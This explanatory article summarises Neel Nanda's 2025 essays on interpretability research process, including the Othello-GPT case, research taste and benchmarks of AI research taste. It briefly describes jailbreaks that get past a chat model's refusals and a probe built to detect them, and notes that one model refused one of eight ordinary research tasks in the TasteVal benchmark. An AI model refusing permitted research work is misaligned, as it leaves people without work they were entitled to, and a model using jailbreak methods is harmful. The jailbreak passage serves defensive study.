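# Neel Nanda's "How I Think About My Research Process": advice on exploring, understanding and distilling in interpretability research

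## Background: Nanda, interpretability and the making of the sequence

Neel Nanda published *How I Think About My Research Process*, a series of four essays on how to do research, in April and May 2025. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essays mainly for people entering that field. They appeared on LessWrong and its sister site the Alignment Forum, where many AI safety researchers post their work. Nanda splits a research project into stages, sets a goal for each, and adds advice on habits of mind, judgement and writing papers. Most of this advice assumes some familiarity with the daily work of interpretability researchers.

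### Looking inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how an AI model works by examining its internals. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. When a user types a prompt, the model combines it with these weights through simple arithmetic, layer after layer. Each layer outputs another list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as input. Nanda said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that researchers can see every parameter and activation but don't know what any of them mean. Training produced the procedure the model follows, which no engineer wrote, by nudging the weights trillions of times towards better answers. Nanda compares working out this procedure to biology.

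In the same interview, Nanda gave the example of an experiment on jailbreaks. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with cybercrime, and a jailbreak is a way of wording the request that gets round the refusal. Nanda and colleagues used a probe to test whether a model's activations still marked such a prompt as harmful while the model was answering it. To build a probe, researchers run the model on prompts already labelled harmful or harmless, save the activations at some layer, and fit a simple statistical classifier that predicts the label from the activations. They then test the classifier on jailbreaks not used in the fitting, because a detector that recognises only familiar jailbreaks would be nearly useless.

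The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, quoted a detection rate of 99.9% for the probe, which Nanda accepted as technically true but warned would impress people more than it should. The activations at earlier layers still carried the information that the prompt was harmful, but the jailbreak had stopped that information from leading to a refusal. Wiblin had described the probe as catching harmful intentions in an AI. Nanda corrected him, saying that it detected harm in the user's request and gave no evidence about the model's own aims. People had also not yet had much opportunity to design jailbreaks against the probe itself, so the figure is a poor guide to how well it would work against determined attackers.

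The simplest probe is linear. Given activations a₁, a₂, … aₙ, it computes the score w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b and labels the prompt harmful when the score is above zero. Fitting the probe means finding the values of w and b that best sort the labelled examples. A non-linear probe replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function, usually a small neural network. It can detect information that no weighted sum would reveal, such as a fact that holds only when exactly one of two activations is high. But its results are harder to interpret. A flexible enough probe may compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations, in which case its success is weak evidence about what the model computes.

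Both kinds of probe require the researcher to know in advance what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in one image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons packs several concepts into each neuron. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo this packing. It rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of the f values at zero. If the method works, each direction d corresponds to one recognisable concept, and the few non-zero f values show which concepts are present at that point in the text. The jailbreak experiment was part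 of a comparison between sparse autoencoders and simpler tools, and Nanda now calls himself "a big convert to probes".

### Nanda, MATS and the demand for advice

Nanda studied at Cambridge, did several research internships and then joined the AI company Anthropic, where he worked on the internal workings of language models with Chris Olah, a founder of interpretability research. By the time he appeared on the podcast AXRP in 2023, he had left Anthropic to do independent research and produce teaching material for newcomers. He later joined Google DeepMind. ML Anthology, an online bibliography of machine learning papers, lists 46 publications under his name.

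Nanda's view of interpretability has changed. In an early project, he studied the weights of a small model trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. He found that the model had learned an unexpected algorithm based on Fourier transforms. Results like this made it seem possible that researchers could one day understand everything important inside a network. By 2025 he had given up that hope. He told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one.

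Nanda had also mentored 50 junior researchers by the age of 26, according to Wiblin's introduction to another interview. He does much of this mentoring through MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. He supervises the projects of a group of fellows, known as his "stream", and many of the papers he bases his advice on came from those projects.

Newcomers to interpretability have fairly obvious reasons to want advice on process. Wiblin estimates that the field grew from a handful of researchers to potentially hundreds in about five years, so most of them must be fairly new, and experienced supervisors are scarce. Nanda also describes the field as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers cannot get by on memorising and applying an accepted method.

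Later events support that description. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and colleagues announced that their DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems that bear more directly on safety. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had made a similar change, shifting substantially away from a long-term agenda of fully understanding networks.

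Even the case for sparse autoencoders is in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence of tangled neurons and could study most neurons directly, without a second network to untangle them. Nanda publicly objected that this stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). The following month Fazl Barez, Tung-Yu Wu and collaborators published a survey of the field. In announcing it, the University of Oxford noted that researchers differ on what it means to understand a model. The survey proposes five tests for an explanation, including how completely it accounts for the behaviour and whether other people can verify it; beginners in 2025 had no agreed list of such tests.

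The other source of demand is the speed of the work. Many interpretability experiments need modest computing power and finish in minutes. In a beginners' guide dated 2 September 2025, Nanda suggests aiming for a new plot every few minutes where the experiments allow it. An interpretability researcher may make dozens of decisions in a day, while someone who trains large models and waits weeks for each result makes few and has a long time to think about each. Much of the difficulty in interpretability is therefore in choosing experiments and knowing when to stop, rather than in running them.

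### How Nanda put the sequence together

Nanda cites his experience supervising more than 20 papers as his credential. In the acknowledgements to the first essay, *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) thanks four people for help and feedback and names Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading language model, as co-author. The third essay also credits Gemini as co-author. For the first, Nanda gave the model a long voice memo and about 200,000 tokens (roughly 150,000 English words) of his past blog posts. He had plenty of posts to draw on. Wiblin recounts that Nanda once set himself to write one every day for a month to overcome paralysing perfectionism.

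Nanda did not specify how much of the wording is the model's, but the raw material was his own writing and speech. The sequence is therefore one supervisor's accumulated opinion, organized with the model's help. Twenty-odd papers are a lot of experience, but the sequence is not a study, because nobody recorded how comparable projects went under different advice.

Nanda writes that the questions his sequence addresses are "far from settled", and he presents his answers as one approach that has worked for him and others, not as the definitive way to do research. The sequence covers strategy, such as choosing a project's direction and deciding when to abandon it, and tactics, such as deciding what to do next. It leaves out coding, reading papers and machine learning concepts. Nanda considers these skills vital and refers readers who lack them to a reading list and to ARENA, a set of coding tutorials.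 He wrote for interpretability researchers but hopes the advice applies to any empirical science where results come quickly, and possibly more widely. He also warns that his experience heavily colours all of the advice and that it may not generalise to the reader.

The first essay is dated 26 April 2025. The second, *My Research Process: Key Mindsets* (2025), followed on 27 April. The third, published on 1 May, is about research taste, Nanda's term for the intuitions and judgement that guide open-ended decisions. The last, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), came out on 12 May.

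The first essay describes four stages of research, though its subtitle, "Explore, Understand, Distill", names only three, and summaries tend to repeat those three. The omitted stage is ideation, which comes before exploration and is when the researcher chooses a problem. Nanda calls this stage crucial, though a beginner with a good mentor can get through it quickly by taking a problem from the mentor.

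Ideation was also supposed to have its own essay. At the end of the third essay, Nanda said a fourth, on choosing a research problem, was coming soon, and linked to a draft of the whole sequence for readers who didn't want to wait. The essay on writing papers came out instead. Nanda posted some twenty pieces on LessWrong between mid-June and early December 2025, but not the promised one, and in February 2026 the Alignment Forum's page for the sequence still listed the paper-writing essay fourth and had nothing on ideation. The gap is awkward because, by Nanda's account, coming up with good research ideas is among the slowest skills to learn, since months can pass before a researcher finds out whether an idea was any good. Newcomers are least able to learn this part of the process by trial and error, and the finished sequence covers it only in passing.

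### Earlier advice

Research advice was already an established genre when Nanda wrote his sequence. LessWrong's topic page on *Research Taste* lists about thirty posts, many of which give such advice and most of which are older than his. Three earlier pieces closely resemble the sequence.

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt wrote the most influential one, *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, which Nanda recommends in the second essay. Steinhardt's central advice is to reduce uncertainty as quickly as possible, which often means not starting with the easiest task. Suppose a project needs two one-day steps to succeed, one with a 90% chance of working and the other with a 30% chance. A researcher who starts with the safer step will spend 1.9 days on average before finishing or giving up, because they will go on to the second step 90% of the time. Starting with the riskier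 step cuts the average to 1.3 days without changing the chance of success. The saved time can go to another project.

Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher, drew on Steinhardt in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, published on 29 February 2024, which urges quick feedback and rapid iteration. One reader objected in the comments that Steinhardt's reasoning suits deep learning badly, because abstract ideas in that field are hard to falsify and researchers learn little from a failed attempt that applies elsewhere. The reader argued that researchers do better to try many different approaches quickly. The objection has some force, because the researcher in the two-step example knows what failure looks like and how likely it is, while someone starting an interpretability project may know neither.

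The third piece, *A model of research skill*, came out on 8 January 2024 under the name L Rudolf L. The author asked researchers what a bright, technically able newcomer would probably get wrong, and arrived at three skills: taste, "paranoia" about one's own results, and communication. The piece gives taste the most weight, using arithmetic to show how a modest edge in judgement compounds. If a proof takes four steps, someone who picks the right move 80% of the time at each step will succeed in 41% of attempts, and someone who picks it 60% of the time will succeed in only 13%.

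The author also suggests that mentors are valuable because they can give feedback faster than experiments can. A large machine learning experiment might take a month, while an experienced researcher can comment on ten ideas in an hour. This advantage should be greatest when results take longest to arrive. In interpretability, a mentor would therefore be most useful for choosing the problem and less useful for the next ten-minute experiment.

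All three skills in *A model of research skill* reappear in Nanda's essays, with scepticism in place of paranoia and distillation covering communication. The two accounts may not be independent, because its author conducted only three structured interviews, one of them with Nanda.

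## The first two posts, April 2025: stages of a project and habits of mind

In the first essay, Nanda gives each stage of a project a "north star", a single goal that guides what the researcher does next. Because the goal changes from stage to stage, spending an afternoon plotting activations out of curiosity can be good work early in a project but a distraction later.

### The four stages

The goal of ideation is to choose a fruitful problem. Nanda suggests that someone without a mentor start by replicating a published paper and then extending it. He says researchers should find out what the field already knows about a problem and what remains open. But on a first or second project, he advises reading only a few key papers and relying on a mentor for the rest, because a literature is easier to absorb after some hands-on work.

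Exploration begins once the researcher has a problem but no definite hypothesis. Its main goal is to gain information, or "surface area", Nanda's term for the range of facts and observations a researcher has about the problem. His example starts from the question "what changes in an LLM during chat fine-tuning?" Chat fine-tuning is the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. No single experiment could answer the question, but the researcher can run many small ones, plot the results in different ways and keep a running document of the most interesting findings, which makes connections easier to spot. Nanda thinks that most of the work in exploration is often finding the right question, which in his example is where the model stores information.

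A researcher can then fairly easily form the precise hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the special token that marks the end of a turn. The model computes activations at this token as it does at every other, and it can draw on all the earlier text to do so, so those activations could summarize the whole request. A researcher could test this by replacing them with activations from a different request. If the model still answered the original request as before, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

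The understanding stage begins when the researcher can write down a hypothesis like this one and has some idea of what evidence would support or refute it. Nanda's outline of the stages describes the north star as convincing yourself of a key hypothesis, while his fuller description makes it gaining evidence for and against. The second wording is safer, because someone who sets out to be convinced is likely to end up believing the hypothesis whether or not it is true. To design experiments, he imagines a world in which the hypothesis is true, works out what else would follow, and looks for a consequence he can check. The ideal experiment distinguishes between several plausible hypotheses and is practical to run, though he admits that researchers rarely achieve this. The typical mistake is too little scepticism. Bugs can produce exciting results, and beautiful methods can perform worse than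 a crude baseline, the simpler method used for comparison.

Distillation begins once the researcher is fairly convinced by the evidence that the hypotheses are true or false. The goal is to compress the findings into "concise, rigorous truth" and communicate it. The claims should fit in a few bullet points, since readers will not remember more. The evidence now has to persuade a sceptical outsider who has seen none of the earlier plots, so Nanda recommends spending a lot of time on red-teaming, or looking for ways the result could be wrong. Some people make the mistake of leaving the write-up to the last minute, although writing often exposes missing experiments; he tells his mentees to start a month before a conference deadline. Others make the opposite mistake of aiming for conference acceptance from the outset and choosing questions that will look good to reviewers.

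The scheme is probably most useful to beginners for understanding why they get stuck. Junior researchers often stall early in a project, and Nanda thinks this is because they believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They expect to have a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and they feel bad when they don't. Nanda considers it normal to have neither while exploring. He recommends having a toolkit of standard techniques, a list of experiments that might teach something, and some tolerance for not knowing where the experiments will lead. Researchers still have to prioritize by regularly asking whether the work is yielding enough information for the time it takes.

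A reader who commented on Nanda's second essay described learning the stages in reverse, becoming passable at distillation first and at ideation last. This is one person's experience, but it fits the diagnosis. University courses mostly set questions that someone else has formulated, so a new researcher may have had little practice at working without a set question.

Projects also move back to earlier stages. A researcher testing a hypothesis may find that it was badly posed, that the experiment made no sense, or that the results contain an anomaly, and each of these calls for more exploration. Drafting a paper can reveal that the findings are much messier than they seemed. Nanda insists that going back at this point does not mean the researcher has done anything wrong.

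### A worked case: Othello-GPT

Nanda offers his notes from a 2023 project on the model Othello-GPT as an example of exploration. The project predates the essays by two years, so any division of it into the four stages is retrospective.

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on the move sequences of 20 million random but legal games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while non-linear probes had error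 rates as low as 1.7%. When the team altered the activations until the non-linear probe's output matched a slightly different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board.

Ideation in this case came from Nanda's unease about a published result. He believed that networks represent features linearly, as directions in the activations, and he distrusted the powerful techniques that Li and colleagues had needed, because their non-linear probe might itself be computing the board. Nanda explained in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that if the representation really was non-linear, many of his beliefs about networks were wrong. He later learned that Chris Olah had predicted a linear representation underneath, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had expected a non-linear one.

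Nanda knew nothing about Othello, so he began exploring by playing it against a computer for 30 to 60 minutes. He then wrote plotting functions and saved the model's activations on 100 games, but had no clear next step. He looked at the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier moves to the current one, and learned little from them. He missed the first hint of the answer, which was that some heads drew only on every other move.

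He made more progress with activation patching. In this technique, a researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one detail, copies activations from one run into the other piece by piece, and sees which pieces change the output. Nanda couldn't find a principled way to alter a game, because changing one move disrupts everything after it. Instead, he took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed only the last. This made one square, C0 in his numbering, an illegal next move when it had been legal before. Copying the value of a single neuron from the first run into the second restored 75% of the difference in the model's score for C0.

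Nanda switched to studying that neuron and collected the 30 moves, out of about 3,000, on which it was most active. In some of the positions D1 held a black disc and E2 a white one, and in others the colours were reversed. Once he flipped the colours on alternate moves, the positions consistently had an opponent's disc on D1 and one of the current player's own on E2. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so if C0 is empty, playing there captures the disc on D1.

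He now had a hypothesis that the model recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than its colour, and the project moved into understanding. The hypothesis would explain why the linear probes had failed. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's. Then c = t × m. No weighted sum of t and m gives the right colour in all four cases, so only a non-linear probe can recover it. On black's turns alone, however, t is always +1 and c equals m, so a linear probe should succeed. On white's turns, the same probe should get the colours reversed.

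Nanda trained separate linear probes on black's turns and white's turns, and both predictions held. The probes were nearly perfect on their own turns, and each worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once he flipped its output. He then reversed the activations along the probe's direction for a chosen square, and the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Nanda called these edits the weakest part of the investigation. He had tried only a few cases, and some needed adjustments before they worked.

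The core results took about 20 hours. The write-up took much longer, and distillation continued in a 2023 paper by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They reduced the findings to one main claim, that the model encodes the board linearly relative to the current player, and added the checks that the first investigation lacked. They compared the new probe with four baselines. A linear probe on an untrained network reached about 35% accuracy and the old black-or-white linear probe about 75%, while the new one reached 99% by the middle layers. They also replaced the handful of edits with 1,000 test cases and counted the illegal moves the model predicted and the legal ones it missed. Without an edit, the model averaged 2.72 errors per case. The earlier team's complicated method reduced this to 0.12, and simply adding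 the probe's direction reduced it to 0.10.

Nanda and colleagues also reported a limit to their explanation. Late in the game, the model often identifies the legal moves before the layer where the probes can read the whole board. It must have another way of finding them, perhaps a shortcut that works when few squares are empty.

The main finding has held up. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) starts from the linear board representation and cites follow-up work by Hazineh and colleagues, who found such representations even in a single-layer model. The project is much weaker as evidence for Nanda's way of working. He chose it as an experiment in doing research quickly, brought a lot of experience to it, and thinks he was lucky that it was so fruitful.

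### Truth-seeking

The second essay covers three habits of mind that Nanda considers important throughout a project: truth-seeking, prioritisation and moving fast. Truth-seeking matters because many apparent insights turn out to be false. Nanda estimates that at least 50% of papers are "basically useless" because the researchers were not sceptical enough, but he gives no sample or count to support this. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he can see a boring explanation for a result and the researchers never tested it, which is easier to check than his estimate.

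He also thinks that telling people to try harder to be sceptical achieves little, because researchers who aren't sceptical enough feel as if they are doing ordinary research. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave a coding task to applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation, and randomised whether a simple coding error would lead to an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were about 20% more likely to detect the error when the result was unexpected, which suggests that people check less carefully when the answer looks right. The experiment did not test any of Nanda's remedies, but it supports his view that checks should be a routine part of the work, since researchers who wait until something looks wrong will miss errors that produce plausible results.

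Nanda's advice depends on the stage of the project. During exploration, the danger is getting attached to one or two ideas, so he recommends keeping most of one's probability on "something I haven't thought of yet" and asking colleagues or a language model for other explanations. He doesn't mind a researcher believing something false for a while, provided they keep trying to refute it. He also allows close study of a single prompt. Too much scepticism is also a fault at this stage, because a researcher may need to pursue an unproven idea before seeing how to test it.

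In the understanding stage, Nanda wants researchers to use numbers where possible and randomly chosen examples otherwise, because they can easily pick flattering examples without noticing. The exception is a claim that something exists, which needs only one real example. In the distillation stage, researchers are tempted to exaggerate, bury negative results or leave out limitations. Nanda says he has received only positive feedback for publishing his own negative results, though a well-known team leader may get a kinder reception than a newcomer.

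He also finds it helpful to think in a Bayesian way, asking how likely each observation would be under each of the competing hypotheses. He considers explicit numbers overkill in most cases, but some invented ones show why the comparison matters. Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and an experiment gives a positive result 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. After one positive result, the probability is

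(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

The hypothesis is still more likely false than true, even though it predicted the result. A second positive result from an independent experiment with the same error rates raises the probability that it is true to about 64%. Independence is essential because if both experiments use the same faulty code, the second result may add almost no evidence.

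### Prioritisation and speed

Researchers can almost always think of more experiments than they have time to run. Nanda recommends writing down an overall goal for the project, which usually takes months; a sub-goal for the current part, which takes weeks; and a concrete objective for the next few days. In the chat-model example, the goal might be to learn what fine-tuning changes, the sub-goal to find out whether the end-of-turn token holds a summary, and this week's objective to swap its activations on 50 pairs of prompts.

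Nanda suggests checking at least once a day whether the current task is still the best one, with a longer review each week. He advises separating time for planning from time for carrying out the plan, so that doubts about priorities don't interrupt every experiment. He also recommends writing a plan with time estimates, mainly because it exposes uncertainties and unnecessary steps, and he expects researchers to depart from it. He considers a mentor's view of the plan valuable, but thinks even a junior researcher may know enough about the specific problem to overrule a senior one.

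Nanda advises choosing between experiments by how much information they yield per unit time. This usually favours running quick, rough experiments first, especially during exploration, when a researcher can predict how long an experiment will take much better than how useful it will be. During distillation, a slow but conclusive experiment may be worth the wait.

It also explains why Nanda cares so much about feedback loops, meaning the process from having an idea for an experiment to seeing its results. A confused researcher needs each result to decide what to ask next, so many experiments have to happen one after another. Ten experiments take under two hours at ten minutes each, but two working weeks at a day each. To shorten the loop, he recommends testing code on the smallest suitable model, training on a little data before using a lot, and keeping results in a form that is easy to plot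 in new ways. He also suggests that researchers log how they spend their time, because inefficiencies are often easy to fix but hard to notice.

Nanda also advises researchers to fail fast. They can lose months to a doomed direction, so he asks how he could find out as quickly as possible whether his own is doomed. He looks for something the hypothesis confidently predicts, or an assumption the whole project depends on, and tests it with the roughest experiment that could prove him wrong. For Othello-GPT, this experiment was the linear probe trained on one player's turns. A negative result would have needed more care, because a bug or a bad setting can also make a rough experiment fail and lead the researcher to abandon a good idea.

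Even with this advice, researchers will still be uncertain about what to do next. Nanda, a former pure mathematician, says he has struggled with this and misses the certainty of proofs. He advises researchers to accept that no one can know the right next step, make a best guess, act on it and watch for signs that it was wrong. He thinks the stakes are low for beginners, since most of the value of their early work is what they learn from it.

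### Where the advice conflicts

Nanda acknowledges that rushing can introduce bugs that waste more time than it saved, and recommends looking first for ways to speed up that don't carry this risk, such as choosing better experiments. With the invented numbers above, if a more careful version of the experiment cut the false-positive rate from 20% to 5%, one positive result would raise the probability from 10% to 64%, the same as two positive results from the quick version. By this rough measure, the careful experiment is worthwhile if it takes less than twice as long. It is also the better choice when the quick experiments would share a flaw, which is likely if one person writes them both in an afternoon with the same code.

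When Nanda first thought of the "mine or theirs" hypothesis in the Othello-GPT project, his instinct was to examine many more neurons before going further. He was late for work, so he instead trained a probe, guessing most of the settings. This worked because the probe was itself a severe test of the hypothesis. The edits to the board were also rough, and they became strong evidence only after the 1,000-case benchmark. In his notes on the project, he admitted he had no idea whether his advice on speed was good for beginners, who have less sense of which checks they can safely postpone.

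The advice on persistence is harder to apply. Nanda tells researchers to be ruthless about dropping weak directions, but also warns that someone who keeps switching will learn nothing. In the Othello project he gave up on the attention heads, which held a clue, and stuck with a single neuron though the question felt too narrow. Both decisions look sensible now, but only because the neuron led to the answer. His advice to junior researchers that confusion is normal in exploration is also hard to apply, since a project with nothing to find is confusing too. The first two essays don't set a stopping point, though Nanda later gave trainees time limits.

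His general reply is that different people need opposite advice. Some researchers spend too long in rabbit holes and need to move on sooner, while others keep waiting for a perfect opportunity and need to commit to something. Nanda tells readers that they probably know which group they are in and should ignore the advice meant for the other. This is reasonable for people who judge themselves accurately, but he warns in the same essay that researchers cannot feel their own lack of scepticism. Someone who moves too fast may believe they are too cautious. A time log or a candid mentor would be a better guide than self-assessment, though a beginner working alone has only the log.

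## The third and fourth posts, spring 2025: research taste and writing papers

Nanda's third post is about research taste, the judgement a researcher needs for decisions with no obvious right answer. These include which problem to choose, whether to abandon a direction, whether an odd result is worth a week's work, whether an experiment will settle anything, and which findings belong in the paper.

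### What taste consists of

Nanda divides taste into four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or that an explanation is too simple. A conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of how things work, such as how information moves through a language model and what activation patching can reveal. Researchers can use this knowledge to check their intuitions and sometimes overrule them. The strategic picture is a sense of which problems in the field matter and what other people have tried. Conviction is enough belief in a direction to keep going when experiments fail, though it helps a researcher persist with bad ideas as well as good ones.

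In *Research Taste Exercises*, Nanda's former colleague Chris Olah (2021) had used the word more narrowly, to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini's usage is somewhere between the two. In *How to win a best paper award*, Carlini (2026) calls taste in problems the most important skill for high-impact research, but he also credits taste when researchers pick an approach likely to work before they can explain why. He emphasizes luck much more than Nanda does. He starts about five times as many papers as he finishes, and all of them looked like good ideas at first.

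The choice of definition affects how someone could learn taste. Testing a research idea often takes months, so under Olah's definition a researcher gets feedback only a few times a year. Under Nanda's broader definition, they also get feedback whenever they predict what a plot will show and then look at it. Nanda prefers this definition because he thinks good judgement is a fairly general skill, and that improving one part of it often improves the rest. He bases this on his own experience. If he is wrong, the definition groups several separate skills under one name, and a beginner who gets better at choosing experiments may wrongly conclude that they are also getting better at choosing problems.

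### Learning taste faster

Nanda compares developing intuition to training a neural network. A network starts with poor weights and improves through small corrections over a huge number of examples. New researchers also start with poor intuition, but they get examples slowly, especially of which projects are worth starting.

The feedback is also noisy. Suppose people with good taste get a worthwhile result from one project in three, and people with poor taste from one in six. These numbers are invented but not far from Carlini's completion rate. One failed project then multiplies the odds that someone has good taste by (2/3) ÷ (5/6) = 0.8. Three failures in a row only halve the odds, and three projects could easily take a year.

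Nanda suggests finding more examples and learning more from each one. He considers a mentor perhaps the biggest help. A mentor's answers are like the labelled examples in supervised learning, while working alone is more like reinforcement learning, in which the learner tries something and finds out later how well it went.

Before asking a mentor whether to run experiment A or B, the researcher should predict the mentor's answer and reasons, because a mentee who only listens may agree without noticing that they would have chosen differently. If the mentor disagrees, the researcher tries to work out what the mentor knew or noticed that the researcher had missed. They then repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they have left out. Nanda says this paraphrasing is one of his most effective ways of learning from people.

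He recommends reading papers in a similar way, predicting the methods, results and limitations before reading on, then asking why the researchers made those choices. Papers are plentiful, but they are a biased sample because failed projects seldom become papers. Nanda also says that published papers often include choices made for no good reason, though newcomers tend to assume otherwise. He wants researchers to start their own projects by writing down why the idea seems good and what they expect to happen, since it is otherwise easy to misremember having expected the actual result. Afterwards, they should ask whether the outcome was due to luck, execution or judgement.

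One of Olah's exercises is to have a respected mentor rate a list of research ideas from one to ten. His post includes a reply from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said that most of his mistakes in research came from listening to mentors' criticism, and that most of his best work began as ideas other people called useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, because people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

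Nanda's analogy raises another problem, because a network trained on one person's labels also learns that person's errors. Someone who had learned to predict Nanda's answers a few years earlier might have picked up his hope of fully understanding neural networks, which he had given up by 2025. As a partial remedy, Olah asks researchers to consider where their own community's taste has been wrong in recent years, and to state the strongest version of a rival school's view.

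Nanda also warns that people generally develop conviction long before they develop correct intuitions. This fits the analogy, since an idea can feel exciting on the first day, but accuracy depends on months of feedback. He often mentors people who are too attached to flawed ideas, and finds that seeing a few of those ideas fail helps a lot. He doesn't want beginners to suppress their conviction, because even badly calibrated confidence can get them through more projects, which gives them more to learn from. But he wants them to step back regularly and ask whether the evidence still supports the direction. Excitement is also a poor reason to switch projects, because, as Carlini notes, a new idea always sounds more exciting than one a researcher has been working on for months.

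### Measuring taste in people and AI

One reader of the essay asked Nanda about *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The forecasts behind it include numerical estimates of research taste, and the reader asked whether those estimates made sense and what they implied about AI progress.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) equate taste with experiment selection, which covers both choosing experiments and interpreting their results. They estimate that if everyone at an AI company selected experiments as well as its best researcher, research would go 3.25 times as fast as if everyone were at the median. They got this figure by surveying eight of their friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They also assume that the first AI to outperform the best human coders will have taste at the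 25th percentile of the company's researchers. But in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and another forecaster put that AI's taste at the 50th percentile or higher. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

Expressing taste as a percentile also assumes that it lies on a single scale, which is more plausible if Nanda is right that judgement is a general skill. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) adopts his definition but divides taste into a strategic part, choosing what to work on, and a tactical part, choosing how to do it. Later benchmarks suggest that AI systems are much better at the tactical part.

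Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured tactical taste directly in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight numerically scored, open-ended AI research tasks, on topics such as choosing training data and fine-tuning language models. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, then writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work with the same agent under the same limits. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

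They define taste as efficiency with computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 40/20 = 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved an average multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best expert attempts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied so much between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier on the other seven was almost the same, 2.25. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, measured relative to the experts' and ignoring computing time, have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

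TasteVal tests the parts of Nanda's definition about designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. It doesn't test choosing a problem (each task supplies one) or deciding which findings to communicate. It also has little to do with exploration as Nanda describes it, because the model can see whether its score is improving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drops were not statistically significant. Even when the score was visible, models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The people with the strongest runs first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored single-run gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

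AI systems do worse at judging which projects are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 did little better than chance, although it had roughly matched the experts on four of TasteVal's tasks. The human standard is also uncertain, because researchers' agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals, and the 77% applies to pairs selected for confident ratings and a large difference in score.

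In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write research proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025, then compared these with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers' ideas only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. Several of the models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best models might do better. Matching other researchers is also an imperfect test of taste, since a good idea may be one that nobody else has had. But when experts rated proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the proposals that matched no human paper got the lowest ratings.

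So the reader was right to doubt the percentiles, at least for AI. A system can be better than experts at choosing experiments but worse at judging proposals, and a single percentile would hide that difference. This doesn't refute Nanda's view that judgement is general in people, because AI skills may be divided up differently.

It also makes the timing hard to forecast. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, the successor to the *AI 2027* forecasts, using Kokotajlo's assumptions. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that AI will get better at choosing problems as quickly as it gets better at choosing experiments, and TasteVal provides no evidence on that.

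### From project to paper

Nanda considers finding the main point in a messy set of results part of research taste. In the last essay, he advises researchers to build a paper around a narrative, by which he means one to three specific claims on a common theme, with evidence for them and a reason to care.

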